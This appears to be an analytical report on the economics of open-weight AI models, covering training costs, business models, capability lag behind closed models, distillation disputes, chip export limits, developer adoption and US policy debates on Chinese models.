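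Amazon can earn money from an open-weight model by renting out machines to run it. If Amazon trained Ergo on as many tokens as Inkling, the final run would have cost about $20 million at the same speed and price. That implies roughly $90 million to $210 million of research computing. At a 30% profit margin, Amazon would need $300 million to $700 million in extra cloud sales to recover that amount, which is less than 1% of the $108 billion that its cloud division took in during 2024.

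To increase Amazon's sales much, Ergo has to attract business that Amazon would not otherwise have had. Amazon already sold many open-weight models from other companies, so a customer who switches from one of those to Ergo adds little.

Alibaba both releases Qwen models and charges for hosting them on its cloud. Developers had published more than 150,000 altered versions of Qwen by August 2026, according to a Hugging Face count cited in the November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* by Xu, Wang and colleagues. Every company that builds on one of these versions is a potential customer for Alibaba's cloud, but it can just as easily rent machines from Amazon.

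### Keeping the strongest model closed

A developer can lose fewer sales by releasing a weaker model than the one it sells. A few days before Meta released Muse Spark Open, it introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger model without public weights. Muse Spark 1.3 was also already out, and Lambert thinks Muse Spark Open was probably version 1.2 with extra safety training. Alibaba has at times offered its most advanced Qwen model only through its own cloud, and OpenAI released the gpt-oss models while keeping its flagship models closed.

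When a developer releases one model's weights and sells access to a better model, the open model serves partly as advertising and partly to take business from competitors' cheaper models. Customers learn the developer's tools on the free model and can pay for the better one when they need it. The developer loses some sales of its own cheaper models, but those usually have low prices already.

The closed model also has to stay ahead of other developers' open-weight models. According to Franzen, Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared less than two weeks after Muse Wonder and scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Moonshot AI released the Kimi model's weights in early November. Meta could still sell Muse Wonder on speed, price or safety, or use it in its own apps, but customers who wanted a higher score could download Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

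### A formal model of openness

Xu and colleagues study how much a developer should release when a competitor is about to enter the market. Their economic model has three companies and two periods. In the first period, an incumbent developer has the only AI model. A deployer, such as a company that makes a coding assistant, pays the incumbent a fee per unit of use and spends effort adapting the AI model to its product. In the second period, an entrant offers another AI model and the deployer chooses between the two.

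Better adaptation leads to more use, so Q stands for effort, quality and use at the same time. Openness, written η, covers weights, documentation, tools and permission to adapt the model. The cost of adapting a model to quality Q is:

- in the first period: cQ² ÷ (1 + η)
- in the second period with the incumbent: cQ² ÷ [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]
- in the second period with the entrant: cQ² ÷ [(1 + η)(1 + η₂)]

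The constant c sets the scale of the cost, and k measures how much the deployer's experience with the incumbent's model lowers the cost of continuing with it. Q₁ is use in the first period, and η₂ is the openness of the chosen model in the second. Both developers choose the maximum η₂ because they face no later competitor.

The incumbent's openness in the first period lowers the deployer's costs right away, which increases use. But it also lowers the cost of switching to the entrant, because published tools and configurations are useful for other models. Both developers charge the low fee in the second period, so the deployer stays with the incumbent only if kQ₁ is at least η.

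Since the incumbent can charge either a high or a low fee in the first period, it has three strategies worth considering:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee, release everything and accept losing the deployer.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee and release little enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee, so that the deployer uses the model more and gains more experience with it. The incumbent can then release more than under Defend and still keep the deployer.

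In one of the paper's examples, the deployer earns 5 per unit of use, c is 1, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and maximum openness is 1.5. The table shows the results for four values of k. Welfare is the combined profit of the three companies plus the benefit to users.

| k | Incumbent's choice | Fee | Openness | Use, period 1 | Use, period 2 | Incumbent's profit | Welfare | Welfare if full openness is compulsory |
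| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.13 | 14.06 | 7.8 | 154.2 | 154.2 |
| 0.20 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 7.50 | 7.9 | 56.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | 12.86 | 9.0 | 145.4 | 154.2 |
| 0.26 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.41 | 5.42 | 13.55 | 9.5 | 158.7 | 154.2 |

The last row shows what Xu and colleagues call the openness trap, in which a law requiring full openness lowers welfare. Openness would rise only from 1.41 to 1.5, but that is enough for the incumbent to lose the deployer. To keep the deployer, the incumbent would need first-period use of 5.77, and even at the low fee use would reach only 5.63. The incumbent therefore gives up on the second period and charges the high fee in the first. First-period use falls from 5.42 to 3.13, which lowers welfare by 13.0. Second-period welfare rises by 8.4 because the entrant's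 model is now cheaper to adapt, so the net loss is about 4.6.

With these values, the trap appears only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top 4% of the range the model covers. At other values of k in that range, the requirement either changes nothing or helps, and at k = 0.20 it nearly triples welfare. The example shows that a trap is possible, but it gives little reason to oppose openness requirements in general.

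The result also depends on experience being specific to one developer's models. Xu and colleagues find that the trap can disappear in an extension where the deployer can take some of its experience to the entrant. It can also disappear if published material is less useful for adapting competing models than the main version assumes.

For open-weight models, the most important assumption is that nobody else can host the incumbent's model. Under this assumption, the incumbent can release everything and still charge 2.5, a price that wouldn't last long under Apache 2.0. If other hosts kept the first-period fee at 0.5 after full release, then with k at 0.26, first-period use would be 5.63 and total welfare would rise from 158.7 to 168.8.

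The incumbent's profit, however, would fall from 9.5 to at most 2.8, even if it kept every sale. The model treats the quality of the incumbent's AI as fixed, so it can't show whether a developer expecting that profit would still pay to train its next AI. It is therefore more useful for understanding prices and switching than for judging whether open release can support frontier training.

### Public money

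A government can fund an open-weight model without having to recover the cost through sales. South Korea's government chose several companies for a national model programme that helps them with chips and data. One of them, Upstage, released a model with 250 billion parameters, 15 billion of them active. The Upstage Solar Team's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) calls an openly available national model a strategic priority for the country.

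Part of the benefit is that Korean text costs less to process. Global models need 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens for the same text, so their users pay for more tokens and fit less text into the model's context. This benefit is a good reason for public funding, but a private developer would struggle to build a business on it because Korean users get it whichever host they choose.

Publicly backed training runs have been fairly small. Solar Open 2's pre-training on about 12 trillion tokens took roughly 1.1 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $1.5 million at the speed and price used earlier for Inkling. On the same basis, the largest K2-Horizon model, from a state-backed university in the United Arab Emirates, cost up to $7 million, and the larger version of Switzerland's Apertus, trained on 15 trillion tokens, cost about $9 million. Inkling's run would have cost $15 million and Kimi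 K3's perhaps $39 million. Many governments could afford the extra cost of a run that size, but they would also have to fund years of experiments and keep their researchers.

Japan's 2024 programme subsidised projects that expanded the supply of computing for AI, according to Xu and colleagues. Governments could instead subsidise each use of a model, but in the formal model this can increase what the deployer pays. In one example, a subsidy of 0.5 per unit can lead the incumbent to release less and raise its fee from 0.8 to 2.5, so the deployer pays 2.0 after the subsidy instead of 0.8. Funding the training of a model that any host can sell avoids this problem because competition limits the fee.

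### Whose money pays for training

So far, revenue has covered only a small part of costs at the two open-weight developers that have published detailed accounts. According to the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings, MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai had about $27 million in the first half. Based on Epoch AI's breakdown of their expenses, that revenue covered about a sixth of MiniMax's costs and less than a tenth of Z.ai's.

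Much of that revenue came from sources other than selling tokens. MiniMax earned most of its revenue from consumer apps, and Z.ai earned most of its revenue from installing models on customers' own machines. Some customers will pay Z.ai for help with a model they could download, though each installation takes staff time.

Moonshot AI's revenue was much closer to what its training seems to cost. If it keeps $2.90 of every $5.40 after serving costs, annual sales of $320 million to $760 million would pay for the $170 million to $400 million of research computing estimated above. If it also spends as much on staff, relative to computing, as MiniMax and Z.ai report, it would need sales of between $430 million and $1.1 billion. Its annualized revenue in June was $300 million, which was below that range but had tripled in a few months.

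Selling access could therefore pay for a model of Kimi K3's size, particularly if large hosts also share their revenue. But this assumes one such model a year, sold at K3's original price. By November, most of K3's traffic on OpenRouter was going to cheaper listings. Matching the billions that Anthropic spends on research computing would also take far more revenue.

For now, investors cover the difference between these developers' revenue and their costs. Moonshot AI raised more than $2 billion in May and was planning a $3 billion share sale in September, equal to ten years of revenue at June's rate. The funding round under way at the time valued the company at $50 billion, or about 167 times its annual recurring revenue. DeepSeek long relied on its founder's hedge fund and was seeking its first outside investment in May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Investors' money can keep an open-weight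 developer going for years, but they expect future profits, so the developer still needs a business model.

Amazon, Alibaba, Meta and Nvidia can pay for frontier training out of their other businesses and may never need their models to make a profit. They can also stop releasing weights when doing so no longer helps those businesses, as Meta did for several months in 2026. As long as they keep releasing weights, specialised companies will find it harder to charge enough to cover training. Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company that invested in Moonshot AI in May, has also trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model of its own, according to Fortune (2026).

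## How far open models trail, and what that does to investment

How much investors will put into a closed developer depends partly on how long its newest model stays ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Most estimates from 2026 fall between three and eight months. They differ largely because researchers test different things and define "matching" more or less strictly.

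### How scores become months

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. To measure the lag, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It used a lenient test, counting an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

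Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. By score alone, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But its uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so under the lenient test it could count as level with closed models newer than Gemini 3 Pro.

The average gap between the best open-weight and closed models was 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so a lag of four months is at the low end of what the index supports.

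METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating that time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

If horizons double at a steady rate, the lag follows from the ratio between two of them:

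lag = doubling time × log₂(closed horizon ÷ open horizon)

In September, Mozilla applied a simplified version of METR's method to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's estimate of four. In Mozilla's fit, the best closed model's horizon was 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model's, and closed models' horizons were doubling every 5.5 months. A ratio of 1.74 is about 0.8 doublings, which takes 4.4 months at that rate. At the same ratio, if the best closed model had a 12-hour horizon, the best open-weight model's would be about 7 hours.

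Open-weight models were doubling faster in Mozilla's fit, every 3.9 months. If both trends had continued, open-weight models would have caught up in about eleven months.

### The lag in December

Progress in closed models has since sped up. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. That doubling time is slightly shorter than Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models, so it no longer follows that open models will catch up within a year. The comparison is rough because METR's new results come from harder tasks, and METR considered its older measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

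Faster progress also makes the same lag in months a larger gap in capability. If horizons double every 5.5 months, a lag of 4.4 months makes the closed model's horizon 1.74 times as long as the open model's. If they double every 3.6 months, the same lag makes it 2.3 times as long.

The newest estimate comes from AI researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same scale over time. For each major open-weight release, Raschka found the first day a public closed model reached the same score.

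| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | |
| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days | |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Ergo scored 323, and the newest closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

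The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so release-day figures show it at its smallest. If Kimi K3 had remained the best open-weight model until K3.1 Pro replaced it, its lag would have risen from 95 days to 195, averaging 145, or nearly five months. Other open-weight models came out in between, notably Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in August, so the true average may be lower. Still, K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release is not evidence that the gap has permanently narrowed to two months.

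Epoch AI's index suggests much the same. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1 at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. In November, Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 and found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with it. If K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on this index too, it is 8 points behind the leaders, the same as the average gap in the spring.

All these comparisons leave out private models. Epoch AI notes that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. The true lag between the best closed and open-weight models is therefore probably longer than the public one. The public lag matters more for income from customers, however, because a private model earns nothing directly.

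### Where the gap is wider

Some evaluators find a longer lag even for public models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public tests. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, expected K3 to do better on benchmarks than in practice. thezvi estimated that K3 was at least four months behind at launch, with a best guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now".

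The gap also varies greatly by task. The first three rows below are from Mozilla, which notes that developers ran most of the tests in its comparison themselves. The last row is from Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of AI agents on tax work.

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | GPT-5.6 Sol, 88.8 | Kimi K3, 88.3 |
| Software-engineering tickets (FrontierSWE) | Claude Fable 5, 86.6 | Kimi K3, 81.2 |
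| Finding several facts in a million tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89% | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 41% |
| Tax work | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 10.8% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1.2%; Kimi K3, 0% |

The tax result exaggerates the difference in quality. An attempt passes only if it meets 95% of the grading criteria, so missing 6% of them counts the same as missing half. Some closed models also did badly, including Gemini 3.8 Flash at 0.8%. But an accountant may need work that meets the 95% threshold, and a customer who has to redo nearly every return saves little by using a cheaper model.

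Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, a broader test of professional work. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means Fable 5 would win about 63% of head-to-head comparisons.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate for vision, from a benchmark of visual and spatial reasoning based on 60 photos of IKEA furniture assembly. Top scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. At the average pace, seven months of progress equals about 36 percentage points. The test covers only three furniture builds, so it can't establish the lag on documents, charts or video. But the results give no sign that natively multimodal models have closed the gap on images faster than on text.

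The estimated lag in cybersecurity is also relatively long. Epoch AI puts it at six to seven months, and in June the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a lag of four to seven months.

### What a shorter lead does to income

In June, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that AI companies earn their margins in the few months after a model's release. Once the model falls behind the frontier, "competition emerges, and margins compress", as Willison (2026) quotes Ball. If the margin is revenue minus the cost of serving customers, the money available for research is roughly:

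income to cover research ≈ monthly margin × months of lead

Suppose a closed model earns a margin of $500 million a month while it is ahead and $100 million a month once an open-weight model matches it. The developer spent $4 billion on the research behind the model and will replace it after a year.

| | 12-month lead | 4-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Margin while ahead | $6.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
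| Margin for the rest of the year | none | $0.8 billion |
| Total margin | $6.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Left after research | $2.0 billion | −$1.2 billion |

Cutting the lead from twelve months to four turns a profit into a loss. To break even with the shorter lead, the developer would need a margin of $800 million a month while ahead, 60% more than before.

The developer could also release models more often. If it released three a year and each stayed ahead until the next arrived, it would earn $500 million every month and take in $6 billion again. That solves the problem only if three smaller advances cost no more than one large one. Anthropic has been releasing models even faster. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out on 9 June, Fable 5.1 on 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Moonshot AI released K3.1 Pro's weights five days before Fable 5.2 came out.

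The formula also treats the margin as fixed for as long as the developer leads. But customers probably pay a smaller premium for a model four months ahead than for one twelve months ahead, so a shorter lead can reduce the price a developer charges even if the developer never loses first place. Faster progress has the opposite effect, because each month of lead then means a larger difference in what the models can do.

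### The argument that nobody would fund the frontier

After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, Ball, by then OpenAI's head of strategic futures, took the argument much further. Ball wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist". If they came to dominate, one probable outcome would be "full AI communism", with AI as a public good rather than a market product. Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, agrees that they slow investment and explains how. Put together, the argument has five steps:

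1. Frontier research costs billions of dollars, and investors provide the money because they expect profits.
2. Most of those profits come while a model is better than anything customers can get more cheaply.
3. Strong open-weight models shorten that period, and competition among hosts then removes most of the margin.
4. Closed developers have less profit to reinvest. Investors also expect them to be worth less in the long run, so they raise less money.
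5. No other source of money replaces what closed developers lose, except perhaps governments.

Ball works for a company that would lose from this, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but doesn't make it wrong. Anthropic's spending on computing confirms that frontier research costs billions. Open-weight developers also couldn't simply take over. Lambert points out that catching up is cheaper than advancing the frontier, and if the closed developers slowed down, the followers would have to pay for more of their own exploration.

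The claim that profits depend mainly on being ahead is weaker. Taboga argues that customers buy a whole service, including software that fits their existing tools, enough capacity, and a contract with a company they trust. Kimi K3 generated 33 tokens a second in Taboga's comparison, while Fable 5 generated 73. Another host can run an open model faster, but it will find it harder to copy a closed developer's access to customers through products they already use. Those customers may stay even when an equally good model is available for less.

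Some customers will also pay a lot for a small advantage. If a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, a model that saves ten more minutes of checking is worth $50 more per job, far above the likely difference in token prices. Leading American models could still bring in most of the money even if cheap Chinese models turned them into expensive niche products, the threat described in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In July, Mozilla estimated that open models accounted for about a third of AI use and 4% of the revenue.

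Taboga reports that futures tied to the expected share prices of two closed developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, fell by 1.8% and 5.0% respectively between 15 and 17 July. This is weak evidence of investors' views, because the contracts trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, possibly with few buyers and sellers, and other news moved markets on the same days. Still, the futures should have fallen further if many investors believed that nobody would fund frontier development.

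Other critics point to the history of software. The blogger tombedor replied to Ball that commercial software is built on open-source software. Taboga draws a similar lesson from the 1990s, when free software moved profits into support, infrastructure and distribution. But thousands of contributors could improve an operating system a little at a time, whereas a developer has to pay for a frontier model's research and training before it has anything to sell. Selling support may not bring in the billions of dollars needed to develop the next model.

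Lambert accepts that open-weight models will somewhat slow the development of the most advanced AI, but doesn't expect them to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. Lambert considers the effect good for society because it spreads AI more widely, limits the power of a few companies and gives people more time to deal with new capabilities. Ball and Lambert agree about the direction of the effect but disagree about its size and whether it is harmful.

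### Whether spending has slowed

So far, closed developers' spending has kept rising. In the third quarter of 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3's weights, Anthropic's computing bill was nearly $10 billion, more than twice its quarterly average for the first half of the year. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annual recurring revenue at more than $65 billion in August. That is over $16 billion a quarter, so sales were running well above the computing bill while the public lag was only a few months. The computing figure excludes staff and other expenses.

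Capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies also quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and June 2026, an increase of about 54% a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). This is weaker evidence about closed developers than Anthropic's accounts are, because cloud companies need the same data centres to host open-weight models.

These figures are strong evidence that open competition has not already cut off funding, but they don't show what will happen later. Companies commit to chips and data centres long in advance, so a fall in expected profits would take time to affect spending. Spending might also have risen faster without open-weight models.

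The shortage of computing power also helps closed developers keep their prices up. Epoch AI found in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. While chips are scarce, hosts of open-weight models can't take all the customers who might want to switch. Closed developers' prices will be under more pressure when hosts have spare capacity and compete for those customers.

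### Published methods

Kimi K3's main method for processing long sequences grew out of published research. Lambert traces it to Gated Delta Networks, a method from late 2024 that academic researchers did much to develop. Moonshot AI published its own variant, Alibaba switched to a related design in its recent models, and Moonshot used the idea at full scale in Kimi K3 in mid-2026.

Moonshot AI says this and other changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as Kimi K2. If that means K3 needed 40% of the computation for the same result, a $39 million training run replaced one that would have cost about $98 million.

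Closed developers can also use published methods, so open research lowers research costs for everyone. Closed developers usually publish less in return, so open research may save them money without helping competitors catch up. The net effect on the lag depends on who applies new ideas faster. Open research clearly reduces the money needed to reach a given level of performance, which weakens Ball's argument.

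### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A follower can send a closed model millions of questions through its API and train its own model on the answers. At Fable 5's list price of $50 per million output tokens, a million answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $250,000, plus the cost of the questions. The closed model's developer may have spent billions on the research behind those answers.

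Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of "distilling" Anthropic's model, according to The Decoder. Moonshot AI denies using Anthropic's technology. Neither Moonshot AI's training data nor Anthropic's customer logs are public, so outsiders have only indirect evidence.

The Decoder argues that Kimi K3's weak results in cybersecurity support the accusation. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts to exploit known flaws, whereas the most capable closed models averaged 20 out of 41. The evaluators tested the closed models without the safeguards that the public versions have. A company that trained its model on the public versions' answers would get few examples of serious hacking, so the model might match the closed ones in other areas but do badly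 in cybersecurity.

But K3 would show the same pattern if Moonshot AI had spent less effort on hacking. The timing also limits how much distillation could have contributed. If the source was Fable 5, Moonshot AI had only 37 days between that model's release and K3's announcement, which is enough for some post-training but not for pre-training a model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

Lambert concludes that distillation made at most a relatively small contribution to K3, while thezvi calls the model "somewhat distilled". Both could be right, because distillation can save a follower expensive post-training work but doesn't supply the engineering, the chips or the rest of the training data. Stopping it would therefore probably lengthen the lag but not eliminate followers. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) argues that unauthorised distillation doesn't justify restricting open-weight models.

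### Chip limits

Chinese developers have far fewer chips than their American competitors. Lambert recalls Moonshot AI's researchers being shocked at the suggestion that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-class machines. Having fewer customers partly made up for the Chinese developers' shortage, because it left more of their chips for training. In the first half of 2025, Z.ai spent about 5% of its computing budget on serving customers, compared with about 40% at Anthropic over the whole year. A model as popular as K3 reduces this advantage.

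Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Longer intervals would raise the average lag even if each new model were only three months behind at release. With a release every six months, the lag would grow from three months to nine before the next release, averaging six. With a release once a year, it would grow from three months to fifteen, averaging nine.

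Other developers would fill some of that gap. The rule doesn't restrict Amazon or Meta, and Lambert estimated in October that new American releases had roughly halved the difference between the best American and Chinese open-weight models. But Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December, was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro and can't read images. A customer who needs both open weights and image input would have to use something like Muse Spark Open, which Lambert ranks below Kimi K3. A slowdown at Moonshot AI would therefore give closed developers a longer lead on images than on text, at least until another company released a stronger multimodal model.

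## Who gains access, and what still stands in the way

Access to an AI model can mean using it, running it privately, changing it or reproducing it from scratch. Open weights help most with running and changing a model. Most people could already pay to use a closed model, and reproducing one requires the training data, the code and the money for a training run, none of which come with the weights.

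The table shows what the release of a model as large as Kimi K3 offers different groups.

| | Using it | Running it privately | Changing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | More hosts, lower prices | No, only much smaller models | Through a paid training service |
| Firms with confidential data | A choice of who handles the data | Yes, though it rarely saves money | Yes, with their own data |
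| Universities | More hosts, lower prices | For short experiments on rented machines | Yes, and they can study its internals |
| Governments without a frontier developer | A supply no single company can cut off | Yes, in a national data centre | Yes, for example for the national language |

No home computer can hold Kimi K3, so individuals benefit mainly from competition among hosting companies. They can run smaller models themselves, but these perform less well. Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

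A firm with confidential data can run an open-weight model on its own machines, but some firms use an outside provider instead. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer-service agent. It told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The provider still handles the data, but Alibaba doesn't. Closed developers compete for the same customers, and Mozilla notes that they include security certification, health-privacy compliance and a promise not to retain data as standard. Open weights therefore matter most to firms that can't let any outside company process their data.

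Open weights let universities look inside models they could not afford to train. Ge and colleagues, for example, could run their image-shuffling test on Google's Gemma 4, a far larger model than any they trained, because Google had released the weights. But researchers often also need the training data to explain a model's behavior, and few developers publish it.

A government without a frontier developer can store a copy of an open-weight model and keep using it whatever happens to its relations with Washington or Beijing, but it can't count on getting the next version. Bresnick, an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), sees early signs that Chinese officials are debating whether to block foreigners from the most advanced models. If they did, a country that had built services on Kimi could keep using it but would fall further behind each time a better model came out elsewhere.

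Downloading a large model also doesn't help much with a language the model was barely trained on. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster uses a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that provided them. Those recordings are the scarce resource, and no foreign developer's release would supply them.

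### What image input adds

A coding agent can use image input to check its work. When Moonshot AI launched Kimi K2.5, it demonstrated an agent that built a web page, looked at a picture of the result and revised the code. A text-only model such as Ergo can inspect the code, but it may miss a button hidden behind a photograph because the code can look normal. A 2,304-token screenshot costs only about 0.7 cents at Kimi K3's original price.

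Kimi K3 entered LMArena's Frontend Code Arena in first place and led in six of its seven categories, according to Mozilla. Developers there vote on websites and interfaces without knowing which model made them. Image training may have helped, but its effect can't be separated from that of everything else Moonshot AI did based on the ranking alone.

Mozilla reports that farmers in East Africa get a diagnosis by pointing a phone at a cassava leaf, even without a signal, because the model is small enough to run on the phone. It is far less capable than frontier models, but even the best closed model is unusable in a field without a connection.

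Private document reading also suits smaller models. Few hospitals or law firms scan the millions of pages a month that would justify a machine that can run Kimi K3. Meta's Muse Glimmer accepts images and is licensed under Apache 2.0. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up about 60 gigabytes and fit on a single H100. It makes sense for a firm to test it first on its own worst scans, because image models differ most on small print.

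### How widely developers use open models

The best survey evidence comes from Mozilla and SlashData, a company that researches software developers. In 2026, 79% of the developers they surveyed used open models and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These three groups add up to 100%, so the figures cover only developers who already use models. They also don't distinguish developers who occasionally experiment with a small model from those whose companies depend on one.

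Open models reached use in a working product or service 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla asked roughly 1,400 developers what made open models difficult and allowed them to name more than one obstacle.

| Obstacle | Share naming it |
| --- | --- |
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
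| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model performance not good enough | 17% |
| No major challenges | 12% |

Security and privacy rank second among the concerns, even though keeping data private is a main reason to want open weights. A firm that runs its own model is responsible for protecting it, as the developer would be with a closed model. The concern was most common in South Asia (39%) and least common in Greater China (18%).

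Mozilla concludes that the production gap comes from poor tools rather than weak models. Developers who had given up on open models mentioned cost and compliance about as often as current users did, but they complained more about day-to-day operation. The gap also persisted at larger companies, which might have closed it if money were the main problem. This is reasonable evidence against cost as the explanation but weaker evidence for tooling, because the survey records what developers blame, and those who gave up may have been attempting harder projects.

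On the marketplace OpenRouter, which measures use directly, eight of the ten most-used models by tokens in August 2026 were open-weight, and seven of those eight were Chinese. Google had received the most text requests of any developer for 51 weeks until DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August. In October, the three most popular models were all Chinese, according to the Reuters report.

But these rankings cover only traffic routed through OpenRouter. They leave out people who use ChatGPT and companies that buy directly from Anthropic, which makes closed models look less popular than they are. They also leave out anyone who runs a model privately, which does the same to open models. Token counts also favour models that do long agent jobs, so a few busy programming tools can outweigh thousands of ordinary customers.

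Lambert claims that Western open-weight models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese models are usually released first. Lambert cites Interconnects' own analysis but gives no figures. OpenRouter's rankings don't refute the claim, because until October hardly any Western model was good enough for a fair comparison. Testing it would require comparing Western and Chinese models matched for size, score and price, with downloads and hosted use counted from each release date. Muse Spark Open should be a useful case, since Lambert ranks it close to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though its restrictive licence could reduce adoption regardless of the model's origin.

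If Lambert is right, many customers already avoid Chinese models when they have an alternative, without any law telling them to.

### The US dispute over Chinese models

On 20 July 2026, four days after Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that some American officials again wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models. According to its unnamed sources, the administration had considered four measures the year before:

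- adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist
- an official advisory, from the National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office, that would discourage American companies from using the models
- an executive order that would let American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach
- Commerce Department rules based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains

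Officials who didn't want regulation to slow innovation had stopped all of them. By July some of those officials had left, Chinese models had improved, and fears about cybersecurity had grown.

The administration also wanted to avoid friction with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that it had delayed adding DeepSeek and more than a hundred other Chinese firms to the Entity List for this reason, even though a panel of several agencies had approved the additions.

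A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China makes the fullest case for restrictions. The committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. The House intelligence committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The two committees expect models to be harder to remove because a company can download one, alter it, rename it and build it into other products. They also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through fraudulent accounts and using state support to sell at prices that American developers struggle to match. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that wide adoption gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing uses it.

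The comparison with Huawei works better for some products than for others. A customer who buys tokens through OpenRouter can switch to another model in an afternoon, and the rankings show that customers switch quickly. The maker of the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, so replacing Kimi would mean retraining Composer 2 on a different base. State support may help explain why the models exist, but it can't fully explain their low prices in the United States, because American hosts pay for their own chips and still undercut Moonshot AI.

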